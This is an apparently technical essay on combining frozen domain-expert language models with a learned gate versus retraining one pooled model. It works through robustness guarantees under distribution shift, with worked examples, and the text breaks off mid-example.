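# Combining frozen expert models with a learned gate, or retraining one model: robustness to distribution shift

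## The choice between gating experts and retraining one model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is used on. It often lowers accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets built around such shifts, reports results for a model that classifies land use from satellite photographs. The model got 55.3% of images right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although its training data covered both regions.

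Training data usually come from several domains, which are bodies of data with a common origin or character. A developer who needs a single system for several domains can pool the data and train one network, called a pooled model. Alternatively, the developer can train a separate network, called an expert, on each domain, then freeze the experts and train a gate, a small function that takes each input and sets how much each expert's prediction counts. The question is which system's performance drops less when the data shift.

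*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) provides a concrete example. Its three domains are Wikipedia prose, source code in more than thirty programming languages, and educational web pages. The code is unlike the other two, which resemble each other.

### What each option trains, and what it costs

To train the pooled model, the developer chooses the proportions of prose, code and web text and adjusts every parameter of one network on that mixture. To build the gated system, the developer trains three language models, freezes them, and then adjusts only the gate, which can be much smaller than the experts. In the largest experiment by Cortes and colleagues, each expert had about 1.6 billion parameters and the gate had about 2.5 million. They gave the pooled model 4.9 billion parameters to match the gated system's total.

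If better code data become available, the gated system needs a new code expert and a retrained gate, but the prose and web experts stay as they were. The pooled model needs a new run over all three domains, usually with their proportions tuned again. Training it further on only the new code would take less compute but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities because new training overwrites the parameters behind them.

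The difference in training grows with the number of updates. A developer who adds four domains one at a time and retrains on everything after each addition does 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of training. Training one expert per addition takes four domains' worth, plus some short gate runs. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Train Separately, Merge Together* for a system with experts for maths, code, tool use and safety, where 5% of the fine-tuning data was enough to train the gate, or router. That sample still has to cover every domain, so a developer who has lost all access to one domain's data cannot train the gate this way.

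At inference, when the finished system is in use, the pooled model tends to have the advantage, because it makes one pass through one network while a full gate needs the output of all *p* experts. If the experts together are only as large as the pooled model, as in the 4.9-billion-parameter comparison, the two systems need roughly the same arithmetic to score a text. If each expert is as large as the pooled model, the gated system needs about *p* times as much.

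Generating text is harder because the gate in the theory of Cortes and colleagues sets its weights after reading a complete text, so it cannot help to write that text word by word. One exact workaround is to draw a candidate from an expert picked at random, score it with all *p* experts, and keep it or discard it. This takes about *p* candidates for every text kept. To avoid discarding candidates, Cortes and colleagues also train a causal router, a gate that reads only the words so far. Each next-word prediction is still a weighted sum over all *p* experts unless the developer drops those with negligible weight.

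### Mixture weights, loss and the gated model

Write p_k for the distribution of texts in domain k. A body of data that draws a share λ_k from each domain has the distribution

p_λ(x) = Σ_k λ_k p_k(x),

and the vector λ, whose entries sum to one, holds the mixture weights.

A language model π is usually scored by its loss, the average of −log π(x) over the data, where lower is better. The loss is stated per token (a word or piece of a word) in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A fixed model's loss on a mixture of domains is the weighted average of its losses on those domains. For example, a model with a loss of 3.0 on prose, 1.5 on code and 3.2 on web text has a loss of 2.57 on equal parts of each, and 1.82 on a mixture of 80% code, 10% prose and 10% web text. The same model has a lower loss on the second mixture because code is repetitive and easier to predict.

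The KL divergence corrects for that. It is the extra loss from using π in place of the true distribution p:

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ_x p(x) log [p(x) / π(x)].

The KL divergence from p to π is the loss of π minus the entropy of p, which is the loss that a perfect model would still have. Cortes and colleagues optimise the KL divergence because the entropy changes with the mixture weights.

If π_k is the expert for domain k and g(x,k) is the weight the gate gives it on input x, the gated model is

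π_g(x) = Σ_k g(x,k) π_k(x), with g(x,k) ≥ 0 and Σ_k g(x,k) = 1.

In a simple example with two experts, the word after "for i in" in real code is "range" 80% of the time and something else 20% of the time. The code expert gives "range" a probability of 0.75, and the prose expert gives it 0.05. If the gate gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gated probability is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.68. The entropy of the true 80/20 distribution is 0.500 nats. Other weights give the following results.

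| Weight on code expert | Weight on prose expert | Probability of "range" | Loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.507 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.536 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.835 | 0.335 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.722 | 1.221 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 2.407 | 1.906 |

Since π_g(x) is at least g(x,k) π_k(x), the gated loss on any input exceeds the loss of expert k by at most −log g(x,k). A weight of 0.9 on the right expert therefore limits the extra loss to 0.105 nats, whatever the other experts predict. However, the gated probability always lies between the lowest and highest expert probabilities, so no choice of weights can raise "range" to its true probability of 0.80. A pooled model doesn't have this constraint and could in principle learn the exact probability.

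If the gate reads the complete text, the values the mixture assigns to all possible texts may not sum to one, because the gate's weights vary with the text whose probability they determine. Suppose there are only two possible texts, one prose and one code, and each expert assigns 0.9 to its own text and 0.1 to the other. A gate that puts 0.9 of its weight on the matching expert assigns each text 0.82, for a total of 1.64. Cortes and colleagues therefore allow only gates for which the total is exactly one. This constrains the gate, since in this example raising the weight on the matching expert for one text requires lowering it equally for the other. A causal router avoids the problem because it sets its weights before the next word appears.

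### Three kinds of shift

Koh and colleagues model training and test data as two mixtures of the same domains, each of which has a fixed distribution. The type of shift depends on which domains have nonzero weight in each mixture.

In a mixture shift, every test domain was present in training and only the proportions change. For example, a system trained on equal parts of prose, code and web text might be used at a software firm where four in five inputs are code. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift and usually judge a model by its performance on the domain where it does worst.

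In unseen-domain shift, also called domain generalization, the test domains have no weight at all in training. For example, the same system might receive legal contracts when its training data included none. Performance is usually averaged over the new domains. Real cases can involve both kinds of shift. The satellite test images, for instance, come from familiar regions in new proportions, but also from later years than the training images. A domain that made up a very small share of the training set is hard to place in either category.

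A domain can also change from within, which breaks the assumption that its distribution is fixed. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when programmers adopt a new library. It is worse when the right answer to the same input changes. If a function's argument order changes, a code completion that was correct last year is now a bug. If a moderation policy changes, a comment once labelled acceptable may no longer be. The survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this kind of change, called concept shift, as the hardest kind of distribution shift. Reweighting and similar fixes rely on some part of the process staying stable, but concept shift changes the relationship between input and answer.

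A gated system can handle one of these shifts and fail on another. Under mixture shift, the loss is a weighted average of the domain losses, so a system that does well on prose, code and web text separately does well on every blend of them. Those three losses don't measure performance on an unseen domain such as contracts. The gate's weights must sum to one over the experts it has, so if all three give a contract clause a low probability, every weighting of them does too. A router that resets its weights at each word can do somewhat better. On a programming tutorial that alternates between explanation and code, it can beat any single expert by switching, so an unseen domain that is a patchwork of known ones may cause little trouble. When the change is within the code domain, a gate may correctly classify the input as code and give full weight to an expert that is out of date.

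The formal guarantees have the same limits. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) presents a method for combining models under shift. Its guarantee covers changes in the proportions of fixed groups whose own distributions stay the same; the paper tests other shifts only in experiments. Cortes and colleagues likewise prove their worst-case guarantee for mixtures of the domains the experts were trained on.

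Experiments mostly suggest that robustness to one kind of shift does not reliably carry over to another, with one large exception. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstood corrupted images yet failed on images from another dataset, and a method that helped on a standard vision benchmark but consistently hurt on satellite data. In reinforcement learning, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the ranking of methods varied with the part of the environment that changed. The exception is *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, in which Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models with 26 algorithms on eight datasets and found that a model which improved on one shift tended to improve on others too. Good results under one kind of shift are therefore some evidence about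 another, but a poor substitute for testing it, especially for gated experts, whose strengths depend directly on having an expert for the domain.

### Neighbouring designs that share the vocabulary

In most large models described as a mixture of experts, the experts are sub-blocks inside each layer of one network, not separate frozen models. A router sends every token to a few of them (8 of 128 in one common model), and training adjusts the router, the experts and all the shared layers together. The main purpose is to save computation. Nobody assigns such an expert a domain, and whether it acquires one is disputed. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and compared the experts that three models favoured in each. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the average overlap between areas was about 0.87 in all three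 models.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at single neurons and did find specialisation. The most important neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of the same domain, but by 15–24% between domains. However, those neurons are scattered through experts that also serve other domains. Both findings have much the same implication for a developer who wants to swap out "the code expert", since a jointly trained model has no such part to remove.

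The system of Morrison and colleagues falls between the two approaches. They train the experts separately, each alongside a frozen copy of the starting model's blocks, and then join them in a mixture-of-experts architecture with a newly trained router. By then, some layers shared by all the experts have diverged, and the method averages them. Combining the experts therefore changes parts of each one, so results from this system apply only partly to fully frozen experts.

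Weight averaging, also known as model merging or model soup, combines the models' parameters, whereas a gate combines their predictions. The result is a single network that needs only one network's compute at inference and uses the same blend for every input. The models must have identical shapes, are normally fine-tuned from a common starting point, and can't diverge too far from each other. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) reports merged models that beat ensembles on unseen domains. By contrast, Morrison and colleagues found that after extensive separate training on each domain, the averaged model scored 6.5 on their overall scale, compared with 31.3 for the starting model and 49.1 for the routed combination of experts. When they left out the heaviest stage of that separate training, the averaged model scored 36.9.

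Model selection picks one whole model for each query. Only the chosen model runs, which saves considerable compute. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys such systems, many of which send easy questions to models that need less compute. Selection allows only the top and bottom rows of the table above. It beats a cautious gate by 0.029 nats when the choice is right but loses by much more when the choice is wrong, and the selector is more likely to choose wrongly on inputs unlike its training data.

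### Origins in speech recognition

Both lines of work began with the observation that training one network on conflicting tasks causes interference. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) trained several small networks and a gating network at the same time, with an error function that made the experts compete for training cases until each handled its own part of the problem. The joint design comes from this work. The mixtures were tested on telling four vowels apart, with 50 speakers for training and 25 others for testing. They learned in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size, but every system reached the same 90% accuracy on the new speakers.

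The frozen-expert design comes more directly from the Meta-Pi network, described in Hampshire and Waibel's 1992 journal paper, *The Meta-Pi Network*. Hampshire and Waibel used speech from six Japanese announcers and trained one module per announcer to distinguish the sounds b, d and g. They then trained a gating network over the modules, without speaker labels. The system recognised 98.4% of the sounds, compared with 95.9% for a single network trained on all six voices.

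That comparison favours the gate because Meta-Pi is much larger. In *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition*, Hampshire and Waibel list 144,000 connections for Meta-Pi and 6,233 for the single network. Meta-Pi also recognised one male announcer's speech 99.8% of the time without using his module, by blending those of the other men. His recordings were in the gate's training data, so the result does not demonstrate success on an unseen domain, though Hampshire and Waibel hoped it pointed that way. Meta-Pi was designed to perform well on average over the speakers. Cortes and colleagues keep the architecture but aim for good performance on the worst mixture of domains that could arise.

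## What a gate can guarantee when the mix of domains is unknown

A developer seldom knows the mixture weights a system will encounter in use, so the most useful guarantee holds for every mixture of the training domains. Researchers first proved such guarantees for prediction, where a model receives an input and returns an answer, such as a star rating for a product review. These guarantees carry over only partly to language models, because a language model also assigns probabilities to the texts themselves, and those probabilities must sum to one.

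### Why fixed weights fail

The simplest way to combine experts is to average their predictions with fixed weights. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) gives a small example, with only two inputs, a and b, in which every such average does badly. One domain contains only a, whose true value is 1, and the other contains only b, whose true value is 0. The expert for a always predicts 1 and the expert for b always predicts 0, so each is perfect on its own domain.

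An average that gives the a-expert weight w predicts w for both inputs. Its absolute error is 1 − w on a and w on b, so its mean error on an even mixture is 1/2 for any w.

### The distribution-weighted rule

Mansour and colleagues instead let the weights depend on the input. Their distribution-weighted rule gives expert k the weight

g(x,k) = z_k p_k(x) / Σ_j z_j p_j(x),

where p_k(x) is the probability of input x in domain k and z is a fixed vector of weights that sums to one. By Bayes' rule, g(x,k) is the probability that x came from domain k if the domains had shares z. In the example above, b never occurs in the domain of a, so the b-expert gets full weight on b and the rule makes no errors. The weights depend on how inputs are distributed in each domain, which a developer can estimate without any labelled data.

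Suppose expert k has an average loss of ε_k on its own domain and none of these exceeds ε. Loss here can be any bounded measure of error that is convex in the prediction, such as absolute error, and the true answer to an input is the same in every domain. If the developer knows the test mixture λ, the right choice is z = λ. Convexity means that the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the separate losses. With L_k(x) for the loss of expert k on input x, the loss on the mixture is therefore at most

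Σ_x p_λ(x) Σ_k [λ_k p_k(x) / p_λ(x)] L_k(x) = Σ_k λ_k ε_k ≤ ε.

The factor p_λ(x) cancels, which leaves each expert's loss on its own domain.

If the mixture is unknown, setting all entries in z equal guarantees only that the loss is at most *p* times ε, where *p* is the number of domains, and the loss can come close to that. The following case has two domains, and each expert is wrong on 10% of its own domain.

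| Group of inputs | Share of domain 1 | Share of domain 2 | Which expert is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | Expert 1 |
| B | 0% | 10% | Expert 2 |
| C | 90% | 0% | Neither |

With equal entries in z, expert 1 gets a weight of 0.1 on group A. On test data drawn only from domain 2, the error is then 0.9 × 0.1 from group A plus 0.1 from group B, or 0.19 in total, nearly twice the error of either expert on its own domain. Changing z to (0.01, 0.99) cuts expert 1's weight on group A to about 0.001 and the error on domain 2 to 0.101. The error on domain 1 doesn't rise, because group C occurs only in that domain and expert 1 keeps its full weight there. The best z therefore compensates for experts that perform badly outside their own domains, rather than forecasting the test mixture.

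Mansour and colleagues prove that, for any δ > 0, there is a single z that keeps the loss at or below ε + δ on every mixture, provided the weights are slightly smoothed. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that, for some z, no domain's loss noticeably exceeds the z-weighted average of the domain losses. That average is also the rule's loss on the mixture with weights z, which is at most ε by the argument for known mixtures. Every domain's loss is therefore at most about ε, and so is the loss on any mixture of domains. The fixed-point step works for fixed averages too, but there the average loss can be large, as in the example with a and b, where it is 1/2.

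This z depends on the true answers. If one z must work for every set of true answers consistent with the experts' known losses, the proven limit rises to 3ε.

### When domains disagree about the answer

Real inputs often have no single right answer. For example, two reviewers can give the same text different ratings. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) extends the guarantee to answers that vary at random and to the negative log-likelihood loss. If the probability of each answer given the input is the same in every domain, and no combination of input and answer is vanishingly rare in any domain, a single z again keeps the loss to at most ε + δ on every mixture.

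If the domains disagree, Hoffman and colleagues still prove a limit of ε + δ, but for a rule whose weights depend on the answer as well as the input. The resulting probabilities may not sum to one. Suppose two moderation datasets contain the same comment, labelled acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other, and each expert gives its own dataset's label a probability of 0.99. The rule scores each label by putting its weight on the expert whose dataset uses that label, so both labels get 0.99 and the total is 1.98. Rescaling them to sum to one gives each label 0.5, a loss of 0.69 nats in both domains, although each expert loses only 0.01 nats on its own dataset.

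No other way of combining the experts would do better on both datasets, because the comment doesn't show which policy applies. A guarantee for every mixture is therefore possible only if inputs show which domain they come from wherever the domains give different answers. Language models have the same problem, but less severely.

### Test data outside every mixture

A mixture of known domains is a narrow class of test data. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, extend the guarantee to any test distribution P, with a penalty that grows with the distance from P to the closest mixture Q. They measure the distance with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by a number α > 1. Its exponential is

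d_α(P ‖ Q) = [Σ_x P(x)^α / Q(x)^(α−1)]^(1/(α−1)),

which equals 1 when P and Q are identical. As α approaches 1 the divergence becomes the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity d_α becomes the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If M is the largest possible loss on one input, the distribution-weighted rule satisfies

loss on P ≤ [d_α(P ‖ Q) (ε + δ)]^((α−1)/α) × M^(1/α).

At infinite α, this means that if no input is more than r times as common in the test data as in the mixture, the loss is at most r times as large. That version is useless if even a few inputs become much more common. Suppose ε is 0.05, M is 1, and 1% of the test inputs belong to a type that is 50 times rarer in the closest mixture. Infinite α gives a limit of 2.5, although the loss can't exceed 1. With α = 2, d_α is only 1.48 and the limit is about 0.27. The true loss in this case is at most 0.06, even if the model got every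 rare input wrong.

Other shifts of the same size do more harm. A test distribution that makes the experts' existing mistakes 3.1 times as common has a loss of 0.155, and its d_α at α = 2 is at most 1.48. Mansour and colleagues use this construction to show their limit is nearly tight. They assume all the experts are identical, so the choice of gate makes no difference.

The divergence is infinite if the test data include inputs that have zero probability in every training domain. For the system trained on prose, code and web text, the guarantee therefore covers legal contracts only to the extent that similar text is reasonably common in the training domains.

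### Choosing one model for each input

The distribution-weighted rule needs an estimate of p_k(x), which is hard to obtain for long texts, and errors in that estimate loosen the rule's guarantee. *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by directly training a router that picks one model for each input. On any mixture, the router is guaranteed to maintain the accuracy of the best source model, apart from a term that shrinks as the training data grow.

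An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing*, gives the argument in full. A scoring function rates each response between 0 and 1. The router's regret is the average score of the best single model on the test mixture minus the router's own average score. Training minimises the worst regret over all mixtures:

min over routers f, max over λ, of [max_π v(π, λ) − v(f, λ)],

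where v is the average score on the mixture λ. Since the inner search for the best model is awkward, Dann and colleagues replace that model with an easier comparison, such as the expert for the domain the input came from.

If the mixture is known, a router that picks experts with the distribution-weighted probabilities gets exactly the same average score as a system that sees each input's domain label and uses the matching expert. Because the score is linear in the router's probabilities, a minimax theorem implies that a single router can match that system on every mixture, apart from errors due to limited data and training. On a varied mixture, this router can do much better than any single expert.

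The proof assumes that the class of routers the developer trains contains the distribution-weighted rule for every λ. A small network may not be able to represent those rules, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee is also weaker for domains with little data. On a pure domain, the main sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from that domain, so it is about ten times larger with 100 examples than with 10,000.

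Dann and colleagues tested the idea on five instruction datasets with 11 open language models, using BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. They compared equal domain weights during training with weights that shift towards the domain where the router is doing worst. When training targeted the gap to the domain's own expert, the shifting weights cut the worst-case gap from 1.64 to 1.08 with one training loss and from 0.58 to 0.23 with another. But with the first loss, the gap to the best model for each input rose from 4.60 to 7.09. The choice of comparison in the training objective therefore matters, at least on a benchmark this small.

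### The minimax game for language models

For language models, Cortes and colleagues pose the problem as a game in which one player chooses the gate and an adversary chooses the mixture:

min over g, max over λ, of KL(p_λ ‖ π_g).

As before, the gated model's probabilities must sum to one. The KL divergence is convex in the mixture weights λ, so its maximum lies at a pure domain. The adversary would therefore choose all code or all prose, and the gate has to minimise the largest divergence on any single domain. Cortes and colleagues can thus replace the divergence on the mixture with the λ-weighted average of the divergences on the separate domains without changing the maximum. They then use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that an optimal gate exists.

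The simplest allowed gate is a constant one, which gives expert k the same weight w_k on every text. If ε_k now denotes the KL divergence of expert k on its own domain, a constant gate matched to a known mixture has a divergence of at most Σ_k λ_k ε_k, much as in prediction. An unknown mixture is harder. When the domains are disjoint, meaning that no text can occur in two of them, only expert k gives any probability to a text from domain k, and the gate multiplies that probability by w_k. The divergence on domain k is then ε_k − log w_k. The best constant gate equalises these values by making w_k proportional to e^(ε_k), and its worst-domain divergence is

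log Σ_k e^(ε_k).

With three disjoint domains and an ε of 0.1 for each expert, this is 0.1 + log 3, or about 1.20 nats. Cortes and colleagues prove that no constant gate can do better, and they present an input-dependent gate as the way past this limit. For the optimal gate g\*, they prove that on every mixture λ

KL(p_λ ‖ π_g\*) ≤ log Σ_k e^(ε_k) − overlap − JSD(λ).

JSD(λ) is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence from each domain to the mixture. It measures how much reading a text reduces uncertainty about its domain, and ranges from zero when the domains are identical to the entropy of λ when they are disjoint. The overlap term measures the remaining uncertainty about which expert would have produced the text, and is zero when the domains are disjoint.

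Cortes and colleagues examine three limiting cases. For disjoint domains, the overlap is zero and the bound is log Σ_k e^(ε_k) minus the entropy of λ. For identical domains and identical experts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero but the overlap is log *p*, where *p* is the number of experts, and the bound reduces to the error of a single expert. When the experts all model the same data with different errors, the bound is a weighted average of those errors.

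That average is a lenient standard because its weights are proportional to e^(ε_k), which gives more weight to the worse experts. For two experts with errors of 0.1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60, and the bound is 0.34. A gate that always used the better expert would have an error of 0.1.

For the three disjoint domains with expert errors of 0.1, the bound varies with the test mixture as follows.

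| Mixture weights | Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1.20 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| One third each | 1.10 | 0.10 |

### The worst case for any model

Cortes and colleagues conclude from the disjoint case that the worst-case divergence falls to the largest expert error, which would be 0.10 here. This is correct for the even mixture but not for the worst case, a pure domain, where the Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero and nothing offsets the log 3. In their appendix, they more carefully tie the cancellation to the entropy of the test mixture.

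A better gate could not close the gap, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Take any normalised model q and *p* disjoint domains. The total probability that q gives to all the domains is at most one, so at least one domain gets 1/*p* or less. If q(k) is the total probability of the texts in domain k, then

KL(p_k ‖ q) ≥ −log q(k),

with equality only if q reproduces the relative frequencies within the domain perfectly. The worst-domain divergence is therefore at least log *p*. This applies to constant gates, to gates that read the whole text, and to pooled models of any size. For three domains the minimum is 1.10 nats, even with perfect experts.

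A gate that gave the right expert full weight on every text would avoid this penalty, but the normalisation rule excludes it because the combined model's probabilities would sum to about three instead of one.

A gate that uses the input text can still do slightly better than a constant gate. A constant gate's worst case is at most log *p* plus the largest expert error, so an input-dependent gate can improve on it by no more than that error. In the example, the worst case could fall from 1.20 to 1.10 at best. To achieve this, the gate would have to lower an expert's weight on texts to which the expert assigns too much probability and raise it on texts to which the expert assigns too little. Cortes and colleagues show that for a known mixture the ideal gate does this within the range of the experts' predictions, but computing it requires the true probability of each text. Their general bound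 does not establish an improvement over a constant gate, since its proof compares the optimal gate with a constant one. In the disjoint example, a constant gate with equal weights already achieves every value in the table.

Real domains overlap, which lowers the smallest worst-domain divergence a model can achieve. For any normalised model, the worst-domain divergence is at least the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the domains, whatever the mixture weights. That bound should be lower for Wikipedia and educational web pages than for prose and code.

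### Why long texts make the cost small

The log *p* penalty comes from not knowing in advance which domain a text will come from, and it applies once per text. For example, if a constant gate gives each of three experts a weight of one third over complete texts, the same model can generate text word by word, using weights that change as the text goes on. Each expert's weight for the next word is proportional to the probability that expert gave to the words so far.

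Suppose the first word of a file is "import", and the code expert gives it a probability of 0.2 while the prose and web experts give it 0.001 each. The gated probability is 0.202 / 3 = 0.067, so the log loss is 1.09 nats higher than with the code expert alone. After that word, the code expert's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.99. If the rest of the file is equally typical of code, the remaining words add about 0.01 nats in total, and the total extra loss approaches log 3. When domains are harder to tell apart, the weights take more words to adjust.

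Log 3 adds 0.11 nats per token in a text of ten tokens and 0.0011 in a text of 1,000. Even with 100 disjoint domains, the increase over 1,000 tokens is only 0.0046 nats per token.

The expert errors in these formulas are also totals for a complete text, and they normally grow with its length. An expert that loses 0.1 nats per token has an ε of 100 nats on a 1,000-token text. With three such experts on disjoint domains, a constant gate's worst case is 100 + log 3 ≈ 101.1 nats, or 0.1011 per token. On long texts, the worst case per token is therefore very close to the largest expert error. This is a good guarantee and needs no elaborate gate, but it depends on the texts being long and on their domain becoming clear early.

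The extra loss disappears in prediction, because the model doesn't have to assign a probability to the input it is given. A gate can read the input, identify the domain and use the right expert without reducing any other probability. This is why the distribution-weighted rule makes no errors in the example with a and b. Much the same is true of a language model that answers a prompt, if the developer measures loss only on the answer. A prompt that contains Python code identifies its domain without adding to the loss. If the prompt is equally likely in every domain and the answers differ, the extra loss returns at the start of the answer.

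### What limits on the mixture are worth

Developers often know something about the mixture, for instance that prose will never exceed a tenth of the inputs. Cortes and colleagues show how to use this knowledge by restricting the adversary to a convex set of plausible mixtures. The optimal gate for the restricted game does at least as well on that set as the gate built for all mixtures, because it has to handle fewer mixtures. They also prove an upper bound on how much the restriction can lower the worst-case divergence, but they do not prove a minimum gain.

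Suppose three disjoint domains have errors of 0.1 and each will supply at least 20% of the data. The worst allowed mixture is then 60%, 20% and 20%, and the equal-weight gate's worst-case divergence drops from 1.20 to 0.25 nats.

Cortes and colleagues give an example in which one expert has an error of 0.01, the other has an error of 0.5, and the weaker expert's domain never exceeds 5% of the mixture. They describe the gain from using this limit in words, but it can be calculated for constant gates on disjoint domains. Without the limit, the best gate gives the weaker expert a weight of 0.62 and has a worst case of 0.98 nats. With the limit, the best weight is about 0.03 and the worst case is 0.04 nats.

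The specialised gate does worse when the assumed limit is wrong. If the weaker domain actually makes up 10% of the data, the gate's divergence rises to 0.11 nats, which is still low. On data drawn entirely from that domain, it is 4.0 nats, about four times that of the general gate. Cortes and colleagues prove that the damage grows at most in proportion to the distance between the true mixture and the assumed set, so small mistakes about the limits are tolerable.

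These figures are also totals per text. On 1,000-token texts, the specialised gate's advantage over the general one within the allowed mixtures is less than 0.001 nats per token. Suppose instead that the experts' errors are 0.01 and 0.5 nats per token. With either gate, the 5% limit then lowers the worst case from about 0.5 to about 0.035 nats per token, because the weaker expert handles at most 5% of the data. For long texts from clearly distinct domains, knowing the limits mainly helps the developer predict how well the existing gate will do, and training a new one would gain little.

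## Whether the theory favours gating over retraining

Even with a guarantee for the gate, a pooled model might do as well or better. Cortes and colleagues argue that a pooled model would do worse when the domains differ enough, because the differences hurt it but help a gate. The identity behind this argument is correct, but it applies equally to gated and pooled models. The case for gating therefore depends on practical limits of pooled models, such as too few parameters or imperfect training, which the theorems do not cover.

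### The Jensen-Shannon identity

Take any model π, and a text x from domain k. The log ratio between the text's true probability and the model's can be split at the mixture probability p_λ(x):

log [p_k(x) / π(x)] = log [p_λ(x) / π(x)] + log [p_k(x) / p_λ(x)].

Averaging over the texts in each domain, and then over the domains with weights λ_k, gives

Σ_k λ_k KL(p_k ‖ π) = KL(p_λ ‖ π) + JSD(λ).

The left side is the model's average divergence over the separate domains. The right side is the sum of its divergence from the mixture and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD(λ), which depends only on the domains and their shares. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the average is at least JSD(λ). Cortes and colleagues call this lower bound the interference floor of a pooled model.

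Their Theorem D.1 rearranges the identity. Let ε_k be the lowest divergence that any single model of the chosen type can reach on domain k. A pooled model of that type can't do better on the domain, so

KL(p_λ ‖ π_pooled) ≥ Σ_k λ_k ε_k − JSD(λ).

The two sides are equal only if the pooled model is the best possible model for every domain, which Cortes and colleagues consider unrealistic when the domains are distinct. They then compare the interference floor with their upper bound for the gate, and conclude that the gate must outperform the pooled model on any mixture where the largest expert error is smaller than JSD(λ).

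### Why the identity cannot separate the two systems

The identity holds for every model, including a gated one. Suppose each of three disjoint domains has a perfect expert and the gate weights the experts equally. The gated model is then the even mixture of the domains, as is a perfect pooled model trained on equal shares of the three. Both have a divergence of 0 from the even mixture and 1.10 nats from each domain.

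Cortes and colleagues find a difference because they assess the pooled model by the average divergence over the domains, which is at least 1.10 here, but the gated model by the divergence from the mixture, which can be 0.

If every expert has an error of 0.1 nats, the condition holds on the even mixture, since 0.1 is less than 1.10, and the gate's divergence from that mixture is at most 0.10. But a perfect pooled model has a divergence of 0, so the gate doesn't beat it. Theorem D.1 can't rule out such a model, because the theorem's lower bound is negative whenever the largest expert error, and therefore the average error, is below JSD(λ). Here the bound is 0.1 − 1.10 = −1.00, which adds no restriction because divergence is never negative.

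As domains become more alike, JSD(λ) shrinks, so the lower bound on the average divergence falls while the lower bound in Theorem D.1 rises. In their main text, Cortes and colleagues conclude that diversity hurts a pooled model. In an appendix, they conclude that overlap raises its guaranteed error and that a gate avoids this increase. Each conclusion is based on one of these bounds, but the first bound also applies to gated models, and so does the second unless the gate improves on the best single model within a domain.

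The condition cannot hold on a pure domain, where JSD(λ) is zero. So even if the argument worked, it would not show that the gate has an advantage in the worst case of a mixture shift.

### The size of the penalty

JSD(λ) is at most log *p* per text, regardless of length. In their smaller language experiment, Cortes and colleagues used three domains and sequences of 128 tokens, so the term is at most 0.0086 nats per token. The gate's measured advantage on equal shares was 0.139 nats per token, about 16 times as much. The Jensen-Shannon divergence therefore explains at most a small part of the pooled model's disadvantage.

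The condition for the gate to win is also very hard to meet on real text. Every expert must come within 0.0086 nats per token of its domain's true distribution, which is far closer than a two-layer network is likely to get. The formal version is stricter still, because Cortes and colleagues state the theorems for the training samples themselves. They used 80,000 sequences per domain, and a sample of that many different sequences has an entropy of log 80,000, or 11.3 nats. An expert with a loss of 5 nats per token, roughly the level in that experiment, has a loss of 640 nats per sequence. Its divergence from the sample is therefore about 629 nats, against a limit of 1.10, so only an expert that had almost memorised its training set could meet the condition.

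A pooled model can also keep the penalty small as a word-by-word gate does, by inferring the domain from the words so far. A large enough network could contain copies of all the experts and the gate, so the best pooled model of that size would be at least as good as the gated one. Cortes and colleagues acknowledge that a pooled model is more flexible in principle.

Mixture shift also does little harm to a pooled model that fits its training mixture perfectly. If code made up a share λ_k of the training data, the model's divergence on pure code is at most −log λ_k. For a share of 1%, that bound is 4.6 nats per text, which is very little for a long file. The training proportions matter much more when the model can't fit all its domains.

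### Limited capacity

A simple example shows how much harm this can do. Data in one domain come from a Gaussian distribution centred at −5, and data in the other from one centred at 5, both with a variance of 1. The developer may use only Gaussians with that variance. Each domain then has a perfect expert, but the pooled model has only one peak to cover both domains. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their centres.

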